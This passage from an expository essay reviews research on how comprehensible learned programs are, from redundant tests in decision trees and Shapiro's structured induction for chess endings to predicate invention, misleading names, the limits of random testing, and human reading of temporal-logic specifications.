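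Gaines thought chess experts would more plausibly use the short forms than the tree or the list, but he did not ask any. He also printed another short version that contains exceptions to exceptions. In this version, if the three shared conditions hold and either A or B is true, the game is lost, unless the king is next to the rook, in which case it is safe, unless the rook is next to the enemy king, in which case it is lost. This version's complexity score is 6.2, slightly better than 6.6, but many readers would probably find it harder because they have to reverse their answer twice. Gaines wrote that experiments with people were needed to find out whether his score matched their understanding.

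### Tests that make no difference

A tree can also give a longer reason for an answer than the answer needs. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, took this small tree from a textbook. It predicts whether someone will read or skip a message:

```
length = long:               skips
length = short
    thread = new:            reads
    thread = follow-up
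        author = unknown:    skips
        author = known:      reads
```

Suppose a message is short, belongs to a follow-up thread and comes from a known author. The tree tests all three attributes and predicts "reads". It also predicts "reads" for any short message in a new thread, whoever wrote it. So being short and from a known author is enough for that prediction, regardless of the thread. But the thread test can't simply be removed from the tree, because it matters when the author is unknown.

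To find unnecessary tests, Izza and colleagues take the conditions on a path and drop them one at a time. If some case that meets the remaining conditions could reach a different answer, they put the condition back. The conditions left at the end guarantee the answer, and none of them can be dropped. The new weather tree also has an unnecessary test. On a rainy morning it asks about humidity, then outlook, then wind, although the answer depends only on the rain and the wind. The old tree had no unnecessary tests.

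This problem also comes from "or", and Izza and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable for some concepts. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of *m* sensors is on. Whatever order a decision tree tests them in, it must have a path on which the first *m* − 1 sensors tested are off and the last is on. That path lists *m* conditions for sounding the alarm, although the last one alone is enough. A better learning algorithm can't remove this path, because every correct tree has one.

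Izza and colleagues then looked at trees from two learning systems on 67 public datasets. The first was a commercial system meant to produce interpretable trees, which they limited to six levels. On average, 32.1 percent of its paths contained at least one unnecessary attribute, compared with 46.9 percent for the other system. The share varied widely by dataset. For the first system, it was 80 percent on the chess ending that Shapiro studied, 9 percent on a soybean dataset and zero on a dataset of handwritten digits. A third kind of learner searches for the best possible small tree, but one of its published trees, for noughts and crosses, has a path with five tests of which only two are needed.

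Larger trees tend to have a higher share of redundant paths. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports results from two systems on a mortality dataset with 118 attributes. One system produced a tree with 56 paths, 8 percent of them redundant, that was right 74 percent of the time. The other produced a tree with 433 paths, 61 percent of them redundant, that was right 76 percent of the time.

Removing the unnecessary conditions is quick. For the commercial system's trees, it took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, whereas learning took 70 seconds. But a person who has only the tree doesn't see the shorter reasons and may draw a false conclusion from the long ones. For example, the path for the short follow-up message could easily suggest that a new thread would have changed the answer. Izza and colleagues worry that an irrelevant symptom on a path might distract doctors from the relevant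 ones. They did not test any readers, and they acknowledge that they equate interpretability with short explanations.

### Whether size is what matters

A program's size matters more for some uses than for others, although most of these arguments assume that a smaller program is easier to understand. In the chess tree, half of the 647 cases stop at the first test and another quarter at the second. A person who only wanted answers would make about two tests per case on average, and never more than seven. The tree's thirty branches would hardly be a burden to her, but they are a burden to someone who wants to learn about the chess ending from the tree as a whole.

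A program's format, as well as its size, may affect how easy it is to understand. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had business students use all three formats to classify cases, judge whether a program agreed with a statement, and decide whether two programs were equivalent. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the students did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one row. None of the students had used any of the formats before, so the result is weak evidence about experts who already read trees for a living. Piltaver and colleagues also cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 50 students compared pairs of programs and found trees more comprehensible than rules, though that study collected the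 students' opinions and did not test their understanding with questions.

Piltaver and colleagues measured both. They used trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, because everybody knows something about animals. The trees had between 3 and 11 endpoints. Sixty-nine people, all of them researchers, staff or students in computing, did the first of four tasks, and 52 of them went on to the rest:

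| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Say which attributes would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% |
| Decide whether the tree agrees with a given statement | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of some animals in a class, such as birds that do not fly | 72.8% |

Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons that varied only this depth. In 13 of them, people took significantly longer when they had to go deeper, and in 16 they found it significantly harder. The number of endpoints had a weaker effect, and hardly any when the answer lay near the top. This fits the chess tree, where most cases end early.

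The number of endpoints mattered more in the fourth task, in which people had to search the whole tree for an unusual property that nobody had pointed out to them. Experience also made the most difference in this task. People with doctorates in data mining found the property 89 percent of the time and students 64 percent, although the two groups were equally good at judging a given statement. The exact figures are uncertain because the task had only eight questions. Someone reviewing an entire program has to do a similar search, so total size is probably a better guide to difficulty for them than for someone looking up one answer.

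When people rated whole trees for difficulty, the number of endpoints predicted their average ratings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Piltaver and colleagues proposed two other measures that take account of where each endpoint lies. The simpler one adds up the depths *d* of all the endpoints, each with a weight *w* for its importance:

c = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

With equal weights, one measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. The other measure adds up the number of branches at each test on the way to an endpoint, and its correlation reached 0.94 when endpoints that covered more animals counted for more. So neither predicted the ratings better than counting endpoints. But only 11 trees were rated, and a rating of a whole tree doesn't show how long people take to use it.

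Wording had effects of a similar size. People compared pairs of trees on a scale where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. On average, they preferred a tree with 4 endpoints to one with 10 by 1.92 points, and a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with meaningless ones by 1.54. They preferred a coloured diagram to indented plain text by 2.31. People also took longer and made more mistakes when judging a statement with "not" in it, and this effect was larger than that of depth, number of endpoints or number of branches. Gaines's exceptions to exceptions may therefore be harder to understand than their score suggests, although nobody in this study read rules with exceptions.

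The largest tree Piltaver and colleagues used had 20 nodes, and they warned against generalising to much bigger ones. They may be right that people rarely use large trees in practice, but the tree that produced Michie's "total blackout" had 177 nodes. A study of small trees about familiar animals can't explain why a chess master could make no sense of the larger one.

People do not always prefer the shorter of two rules, either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* gathered about 3,000 judgements of rules from people online, who showed no strong preference for short rules and, in some subject areas, a weak preference for longer ones. This doesn't contradict Piltaver and colleagues, because these people were judging how plausible the rules were, not using them on new cases. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed even if, like the thread in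 the message tree, it has no effect on the answer.

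## Dividing a learned program into named parts

When Michie described the unreadable chess tree in 1984, he proposed as a remedy learning tools that let people break a large problem into subproblems, and those into smaller ones, as careful programmers do when they write code by hand. ID3 had no such facility, but Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, had already used it this way on a chess ending. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), he had experts divide the ending into small named problems and let ID3 learn a separate tree for each. He called the method structured induction.

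### A pawn one step from promotion

White has a king and a pawn, with the pawn on the square a7. Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's move. If the pawn safely reaches a8 and becomes a queen, White should normally win. White can win 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions of this kind. None of the chess books that Shapiro consulted covered these positions.

Shapiro and his advisers, who included the former Scottish champion Danny Kopec, reasoned that White fails to win only if something delays the pawn and Black can profit from the delay. They made each kind of delay a subproblem. White's king may be in check or may be standing on a8 in the pawn's way. Black may be threatening checkmate. Black may also win the new queen with a skewer, in which the rook checks the king and takes the queen behind it when the king moves away.

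Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* described how the expert, when questioned, looked at a position and said what he needed to know to judge it. After several positions, his list settled at about half a dozen properties. He could not say how he combined them, so ID3 learned this from his verdicts on examples. If a property was too complicated to program directly, it became a subproblem with its own list of properties.

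Shapiro allowed no tree more than seven attributes, and he tried to keep the code for each attribute short enough to fit on a screen. When one attribute grew to 55 lines, he divided it into five shorter ones and had ID3 learn how to combine them. He ended up with nine trees on four levels. The top one asks these questions in order:

| Question | If yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
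| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the pawn? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

In chess terms, White wins if it can safely take the rook. Otherwise White wins unless Black can exploit a delay, guards a8, has left White without a legal move, or can force a delayed skewer. In a delayed skewer, the rook first gives a check that drives the king into line with the new queen.

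The questions about delays and delayed skewers each lead to another tree. The tree for delays tests whether Black profits from a threat of checkmate (821 positions), a king on a8 (3,152), a check (32,698), a double attack on the king and new queen (6,962) or a hidden check (30). A player who wants to know why White can't win a position can follow the answers down the levels until she finds a reason that satisfies her.

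All nine trees are chains, in which each test either gives the answer or leads to a single further test. Shapiro had also noticed this shape in his trees for an easier pawn ending, and thought it might reflect how the expert saw the problem.

### One tree in place of nine

Shapiro also gave ID3 all 36 programmed attributes at once, without the subproblems. By varying its settings he obtained 50 different trees, each correct on every position, with an average of 95.6 nodes. Michie considered such trees useless to people and called one with 83 nodes a theory "for Martians". The nine small trees, which were meant for people, are slightly larger in total, with 108 nodes as Shapiro printed them, although Gaines gives the total as 122. The single trees also took 15.5 percent less computation to run on average.

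This is a problem for any measure of comprehensibility that only counts nodes. With the nine trees, a reader never has to consider more than seven questions at a time, and she can tell from each tree's name what its answer means. In a single tree, she has to follow a branch to "won" or "not won", because no group of tests along the way has a separate meaning.

One could also merge Shapiro's trees by pasting each one in wherever its name appears. Every "no" from a pasted tree would then need its own copy of all the questions that follow. The merged tree would have 2,247 endpoints, including those that no position can reach. Gaines avoided the copying by letting branches rejoin, which left about forty tests in one diagram. He drew boxes around the former subproblems, but still judged the combined structure incomprehensible. Dividing the program helped, though he found even the nine separate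 trees "fairly difficult to understand".

The subproblems also let ID3 produce the nine trees from only 61 examples. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same examples without the subproblems, its trees were right on only 72.1 percent of positions, compared with 62 percent for always answering "won". A correct single tree took about 170 examples, so he estimated that the experts' division of the problem saved about 110.

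Gaines doubted that dividing the problem was the experts' main contribution. He gave his own learning system, which produces defaults with exceptions, the 36 attributes but not the subproblems. The system's solution was about as compact as the one he had built from Shapiro's parts, and the top level was largely the same. He concluded that most of the experts' knowledge was in the attributes. But the parts of the system's solution had no names, and it handled some rare positions differently from the experts' version. Gaines thought chess experts should examine those differences, so his result is better evidence about the solution's size than about whether a player would understand it.

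He was right that the attributes contain a great deal. Their code averaged about fifteen statements per attribute, or roughly 540 handwritten statements in total. Anyone who reads only the trees has to trust that this code does what the attributes' names suggest.

### The experts' time

The work took about ten person-weeks. After four weeks, Shapiro had a complete set of trees that was right on 99.1 percent of positions. He and Kopec spent the other six weeks on the rest:

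| Examples supplied so far | Positions still wrong |
|---|---|
| 101 | 1,918 |
| 181 | 227 |
| 261 | 69 |
| 364 | 15 |

Shapiro could count these errors only after the last stage, when he first had a complete table of correct values. The table exposed the final 15 errors. The program could print the reasons for its answers in words, which helped him correct all 15 in less than two hours. Readable parts seem to have made the errors easy to repair, but people who had worked with those parts for weeks had not found the errors without the table.

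The method became faster with practice. Shapiro taught it to a graduate student, Robert Reinke, who needed less than two weeks to extend the work to cover whether Black could win.

Commercial users adopted structured induction more readily than researchers did. An early system, WILLARD, forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Michie reported that it had thirty modules, each with one decision rule, in a hierarchy about four levels deep. Its builders used about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations, or fewer than five per module on average. WILLARD compared favourably with the national storm forecasting centre on "a number of test cases", though Michie did not say how many. Nobody had a table of correct forecasts for the other situations, so WILLARD's reliability there depended heavily on whether the forecasters had divided the problem sensibly.

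Much larger systems followed. Muggleton and Michie's *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* describes one at Siemens with 30,000 rules, which took nine person-years to develop. That is about fourteen rules per working day, compared with the few a day that Quinlan expected from interviewing experts. Muggleton had designed the software that the commercial tool for both systems was based on, so these reports are not disinterested.

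The method's main drawback is that a specialist has to be available for long periods. Michie compared getting one to spend time on a software project to making water flow uphill. As technical director of a company, he had written a fixed number of the specialist's hours per month into each contract. Universities could not do this, which he thought was the main reason researchers had neglected structured induction.

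### Machines that propose the parts

A learning system that found the subproblems itself would need less of the expert's time. *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* (Muggleton, 1987) presented a system that suggests new concepts for a person to judge. Duce starts with examples written as rules, looks for the rewrite that would remove the most symbols, and proposes it to the user.

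Michie and Hayes-Michie illustrate one kind of rewriting with two tasks for a robot that handles blocks:

```
task 1  IF  B is on A  AND  C is on B  AND  get B
task 2  IF  B is on A  AND  C is on B  AND  get A
```

The tasks share two conditions. Duce proposes a new term for the pair and asks what to call it. The user types "stack", and the rules become:

```
stack   IF  B is on A  AND  C is on B
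task 1  IF  stack  AND  get B
task 2  IF  stack  AND  get A
```

Suppose that *r* rules share *s* conditions. Before the change, the shared conditions take up *rs* symbols. Afterwards, the new term appears once in each rule and once at the head of its own definition, which also lists the *s* conditions. The number of symbols saved is

rs − (r + s + 1) = (r − 1)(s − 1) − 2

The robot example is too small to benefit from a new term, which makes it one symbol longer. With ten rules that share three conditions, a new term saves 16 symbols. A combination of conditions can recur often even if people have no word for it, so Duce lets the user reject the new term.

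Another of Duce's rewritings drops conditions. If one rule describes a fish as large, with gills, fins and scales, and another describes a fish as small, with gills, scales and a tail, Duce may suggest that anything with gills and scales is a fish. The new rule changes which cases the learned program accepts, so the user has to decide whether it is true.

Muggleton applied Duce to Shapiro's pawn ending, and Ivan Bratko, who knew chess well, found the new concepts it produced meaningful. According to Gaines, Duce produced a correct solution in much less time than Shapiro had needed, with 13 subproblems and 553 rules, an average of more than forty rules per subproblem. A reader would still have to read far longer definitions than Shapiro's limits allowed, though Bratko may well have recognised every concept.

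### A relation called p1

In inductive logic programming, this kind of step is called predicate invention. Suppose that a system knows only the relations "father" and "mother" and has to define "great-grandparent". Without a new relation it needs eight clauses, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations:

```
p(A,D) :- father(A,B), father(B,C), father(C,D).
p(A,D) :- father(A,B), father(B,C), mother(C,D).
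p(A,D) :- father(A,B), mother(B,C), father(C,D).
p(A,D) :- father(A,B), mother(B,C), mother(C,D).
p(A,D) :- mother(A,B), father(B,C), father(C,D).
p(A,D) :- mother(A,B), father(B,C), mother(C,D).
p(A,D) :- mother(A,B), mother(B,C), father(C,D).
p(A,D) :- mother(A,B), mother(B,C), mother(C,D).
```

If it invents a relation `p1`, which means "parent", three clauses are enough:

```
p(A,D)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
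p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Each further generation would double the number of clauses in the first version and add one condition to the second. For shorter definitions the invention saves less, or nothing. Counting predicate names and variables, as in the measure of textual complexity described earlier, gives these totals for four family relations:

| Relation | Without `p1` | With `p1` |
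|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The definition of "ancestor" is short in both versions because it is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y or a parent of some ancestor of Y.

### Seventy-eight students and a family tree

In April 2016, Muggleton and colleagues used these four relations to test whether an invented relation makes a program easier to understand. Their participants were 87 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had all taken a Prolog course. Three did not finish and six answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, which left 78.

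Each student answered seven questions about each of the four programs. Some saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. Two of each student's four programs included the invented relation. The experimenters also asked every student to give the relation `p` a meaningful name, some before the seven questions and some after.

Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four programs. The difference was 1.55 points out of 7 for "grandfather" (p = 0.03) and 1.12 for "great-grandparent" (p = 0.069). Only the "grandfather" difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and Muggleton and colleagues report no significant effect for the other two programs.

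Students who worked out what a relation meant did much better on the questions:

| Relation | Named it correctly | Their mean score | Named it wrongly | Their mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name, and their averages were lower still. All four differences in scores between students who gave right and wrong names are significant (p < 0.001), but they do not show that finding the name caused the better answers. Students who were good at reading Prolog would probably do well at both naming and answering. The order of the tasks is a better test because the experimenters controlled it. Asking students to think of a name first did not generally raise their scores. Some people do find naming useful, though.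 In a pilot study with 16 computing students in London, some wrote names beside the relations before answering, without being told to.

The invented relation helped much less than one might expect from the table of lengths. Its clearest benefit was for "great-grandparent", where `p1` cuts the program to a quarter of its length, but only among students who were given unfamiliar names and did the naming task last. They scored 1.59 points higher with `p1`, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). For "grandfather", where `p1` makes the program longer, its effect depended on whether the other names were familiar (p = 0.017). With so many combinations of conditions, one or two results of this size could arise by chance.

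The eight-clause version of "great-grandparent" did less harm than one might expect. Across all 78 students, that problem had the highest average score of the four, about 6.2 out of 7, although about half of them would have seen the long version. The eight clauses follow an obvious pattern, and a reader who notices it can stop after two or three lines. The students had also already done two similar problems.

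"Ancestor" was the hardest, with an average score of about 4.2, even though its program is short. Students who misnamed it scored about as well as random guessing. Following a definition that refers to itself is probably harder than reading a long list of similar clauses, but everyone did "ancestor" last, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the drop.

### Problems with no words for their parts

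Every student already knew what a parent was, and Shapiro's experts knew what a skewer was. A project funded by the US Army from 1986 to 1988 instead aimed at what Michie and Hayes-Michie called "ultra-complex domains", where no effective human concepts exist and experts cannot construct any. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted machines to find concepts for such problems and then teach them to people.

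Their first candidate was the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess writers had believed since 1851 that the knight's side could usually draw by reaching a certain defensive position. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, an authority on endings, prepared for about three months with some sample solutions but no access to the table, and filled more than 200 pages with notes. He then played ten winning positions against the table, winning eight and giving up on two after about seventy moves each. By his own calculation, he took about 2.6 times as many moves as perfect play required.

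Roycroft had divided the ending into five phases. He could describe the third precisely, because it ends in one of a few known positions. The fourth takes more than twenty moves, and he wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". His performance suggested to Michie and Hayes-Michie that an expert could partly master this ending, so they moved on to a harder one, king and queen against king and two bishops.

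Thirteen chess masters and analysts were asked to describe the phases, or any other features, of a perfect win that lasted 71 moves. Only three replied. One saw no particular phases. Another counted three, ending at moves 10, 43 and 71, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60, but then asked of these phases, "are they really there?" He suspected that the sequence had no overall pattern a player could follow, and that teachers would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary".

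Three replies is a small sample, and the masters had only one game to work from. Even so, the two who found phases agreed on no boundary before the end. The masters had words for short manoeuvres, such as pins and squeezes, but none for the larger parts that would organise the whole. Decades later, Schut and colleagues had similar trouble with the concepts they extracted from AlphaZero. They could illustrate these concepts with puzzles but describe them only loosely.

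Duce's method is hard to apply here because it relies on a user who can recognise a good concept when the machine proposes one. By the end of the project, Michie and Hayes-Michie were testing automatic concept formation on the much easier problem of deciding whether a position with two kings and a rook is legal, which any chess player can already explain. They hoped to work up to harder problems.

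### When the name fits better than the definition

Cigol, Duce's successor, could invent relations as well as simple terms. In the session that Michie and Hayes-Michie print, the user gives it two positions that are illegal because the kings are touching. In one the white king is on c4 and the black king on d5, and in the other they are on c5 and d6. The rook is on h1 both times. Cigol responds with a new relation, `p39`, and asks what to call it. In words, its proposal is:

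```
A position is illegal IF
    White's king stands anywhere on the c-file
    AND Black's king stands anywhere on the d-file
    AND the rook stands on h1
    AND p39 holds from the rank of White's king to the rank of Black's

p39 holds from 4 to 5
p39 holds from 5 to 6
```

The user types "adjacent", which is a sensible name, but the definition it labels consists of two facts. These cover only two of the 14 ways for two kings on these files to be one rank apart, though anyone who reads the renamed program will think that it recognises kings on neighbouring ranks. For example, nothing in the program makes the position illegal when the white king is on c5 and the black king is on d4, even though the kings are touching. The program also misses the eight cases where the kings stand side by side on the same rank.

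Michie and Hayes-Michie knew that the definition was partial, and Cigol could extend it with more examples. They remarked that in another subject the same relation might have been called "successor", meaning the next number up. Both names fit the two facts, but a reader would expect different answers about c5 and d4 depending on which name was used. The label `p39` didn't help a reader understand the relation, but it gave her no reason to skip the definition.

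Even a complete and correct program can have names that mislead. The part of Shapiro's program that deals with checks tests whether there is "a good delay for Black" because White's king is in check. It classifies 34,062 positions with the king in check and finds no good delay in 1,364 of them. White must still deal with the check first in those positions, so there is a delay in the ordinary sense, but Black can't take advantage of it. In the English version of the top-level rule that Michie printed, the condition is just "a simple delay", which a reader could easily take literally. Another of Shapiro's attributes is named `simpl`, for "a very simple pattern", but it covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check. Shapiro printed its code to show how hard such code is to understand.

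A language model can now answer Cigol's request for a name in place of a person. This could remove much of the labour that structured induction required and give readers the familiar words that seemed to help the students in Osnabrück. But a model given only those two facts would have no better grounds than the user for choosing between "adjacent" and "successor". If it chose the name without a person looking at the definition, the program would also miss a check that was built into Duce and Cigol.

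The family tree experiment measured the benefit of familiar names, but all of those names were accurate, so it can't show how serious this risk is. To measure the harm of a wrong name, an experimenter could give one group of readers the program with `p39` and another group the same program with "adjacent", and ask both what the program would output for kings on c5 and d4.

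## Whether people can find the faults in a program they can read

A learned program can have short rules, suitable attributes and accurate names but still give wrong answers. The most direct way to look for these errors is to run the program on cases with known answers.

### How much a clean test rules out

For a chess ending with a complete table, a computer can test a program on every position and show whether it is always right. Some other programs can also be tested completely. Massalin's four instructions accept 4.3 billion different inputs, but a modern processor can try them all in well under a minute.

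Most programs face far too many cases, so a tester draws some at random. Suppose that a program is wrong on a share *e* of the cases it will meet. It gets one random case right with probability 1 − e, so the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95 percent confidence can rule out any error rate that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. When *e* is small, the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, so the limit is

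e ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, the tester can therefore rule out only error rates above about 1 percent. Programs with fewer errors pass quite easily:

| True error rate | Chance of passing 300 tests | Clean tests needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | About 3 million |

Shapiro's pawn ending is an example, because the table later made it possible to count his errors exactly. After four weeks, his trees were wrong on 1,918 of 209,718 positions and would have had a 6 percent chance of passing 300 random tests. By the end they were wrong on 15 positions, and a tester would have needed to try about 42,000 random positions for a 95 percent chance of finding even one error.

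Commercial systems sometimes went into use after far fewer tests. Michie described EARL, which an insurance company was using to diagnose faults in large electrical transformers that cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million to repair or replace. In all 30 test cases, EARL gave the same diagnosis as the expert it was based on. If those cases were a random sample, they rule out only disagreement rates above 9.5 percent. Because the tests compared EARL with that expert, they could not reveal any mistakes it had learned from the expert.

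The formula does not include the total number of possible cases, so three hundred clean tests are equally good evidence about a program for ten thousand cases and one for a hundred million. Quinlan had derived a similar result for learning. Under certain assumptions, a rule's accuracy depends on the size of the training set and not on the number of possible cases. Michie found this counter-intuitive.

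However, the test cases must have the same mix as the cases the program will be used on. A hospital that tests a program on last year's patients learns little about how it will handle a new disease. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a program that fails only on the rarest and most dangerous cases looks excellent.

The tester also has to choose a program before drawing the test cases. On large problems, ID3 instead keeps building new trees until one correctly classifies a user-chosen number of new cases. If twenty successive trees were each wrong on 1 percent of cases, and each faced 300 new ones, the chance that at least one would pass is 63 percent. The tree that passes therefore needs another test on fresh cases.

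### What a computer can prove about a program

A proof can cover all cases at once. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about different kinds of program. One question is whether a few facts about a case guarantee the program's answer, whatever the other facts are. Answering it means verifying a simple specification, such as "a rainy, windy morning is always unsuitable".

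A computer can easily check whether a decision tree meets a specification. It follows every branch that agrees with the given facts and checks the endpoints it reaches. In the first weather tree, rain and wind lead only to the endpoint N, so the specification holds. Even in a large tree, the computer never has to visit an endpoint twice.

Many popular learning systems, such as random forests, instead build a large number of trees and let them vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the analysis to these combinations. On all four questions below, voting trees turn out to be in the same class of difficulty as a neural network:

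| Question | One tree | Many trees voting, or a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How few facts would have to change to alter the answer? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many of the cases that fit these facts get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

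"Polynomial time" means the work grows moderately with the size of the program. For all the other classes in the table, the worst-case time of every known method grows exponentially with the program's size. Computer scientists believe the last two classes are harder than NP.

Even for a single decision tree, finding the shortest reason for an output is much harder than finding a reason with no unnecessary conditions. The method of Izza and colleagues quickly finds a reason of the latter kind by dropping unnecessary conditions one at a time, but a shorter reason made of different conditions may still exist.

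A small construction shows why voting makes trees hard to check. Take a formula with *k* brackets joined by "and", each containing three conditions joined by "or". A tree with three tests can decide whether one bracket is true. Use one such tree for each bracket, and add *k* − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2*k* − 1 votes is *k*, so the combined answer is "yes" only if every bracket is true. Finding out whether the trees can ever answer "yes" together means finding out whether all the brackets can be true at once, which is an NP-complete problem. Yet a person could read any one of these trees in a few seconds. Bassan and colleagues proved that all four questions stay hard even when every tree is below a small fixed size.

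The number of trees matters more. A computer can pick one endpoint from each tree, check whether a single case could reach all of them, and count the votes. With *k* trees of *m* endpoints each, there are mᵏ combinations to try. Three trees with 100 endpoints each give a million, while a hundred trees with four endpoints each give about 10⁶⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when a computer has to explain the result, although people would probably find each shallow tree easier to read.

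These results concern the worst case, and specialised software can handle some real ensembles. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures human understanding, and it clearly doesn't capture what Michie cared about. It rates Quinlan's 177-node tree as easy, since a computer could quickly answer the first three questions about it, but the same tree had left a chess master with a "total blackout".

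No tool can check every program correctly if programs can have loops and unlimited memory. Suppose a tool could decide, for any program, whether it always outputs "safe". Someone could then write a program that runs the tool on the program's own text. The program outputs "unsafe" if the tool's result is that it always outputs "safe", and outputs "safe" otherwise. Either way, the tool is wrong about this program. This argument is related to Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. People can still prove many individual programs correct, and a proof checker can confirm each step.

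But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. Proving that the weather tree rejects all rainy, windy mornings does not show that it should reject them. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Someone therefore has to read the specification and check whether it is right.

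### Reading a specification

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time. None of the papers included an experiment in which anyone but its own authors tried to interpret a specification.

Siu and his co-authors then ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such notations. Participants judged plans for capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team. Each problem showed a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win.

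A simplified example might look like this:

```
G[0,20] (blue is at least 2 squares from red)
F[0,20] (blue is on the flag)
```

`G[0,20]` means "at every step from 0 to 20" and `F[0,20]` means "at some step from 0 to 20". A robot that wins by fetching the flag and carrying it home meets both conditions, but so does a robot that reaches the flag and stays there, which does not win. The specification is therefore invalid because it does not require the robot to return home.

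Before the test, participants learned the rules of the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications from a set of 60. They could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time could expect 50 percent, more than the average participant got.

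More often than not, people judged valid specifications correctly (d = 0.82, a large effect) and misjudged those that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, a winning plan is quick to find, but stopping there leaves the losing plan undiscovered.

Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format did not significantly affect accuracy, although people preferred the text. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, but the longest specification had only 49 symbols. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28), but there were only 13 of them, and they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

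### Looking for the plan that fails

Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried to make people search more actively. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy.

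A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw plans that met the specification, either three winning plans to answer "valid" or one losing plan to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
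| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With about fifteen people per group after exclusions, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gain of ten percentage points, so drawing plans may still help. But many errors remained despite the extra work. Without feedback, 34 percent of the plans people drew did not meet the specification.

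The plans people drew also show how someone can understand a specification but misjudge whether it is valid. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn plans that met it. They understood the specification well enough to find winning plans, but missed that a losing plan could meet it too. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find plans that barely meet a specification and show them to the reader, but they did not test this.

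Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" did not reappear in this experiment, though it did in a later one with programmers.

### Programmers and assertions

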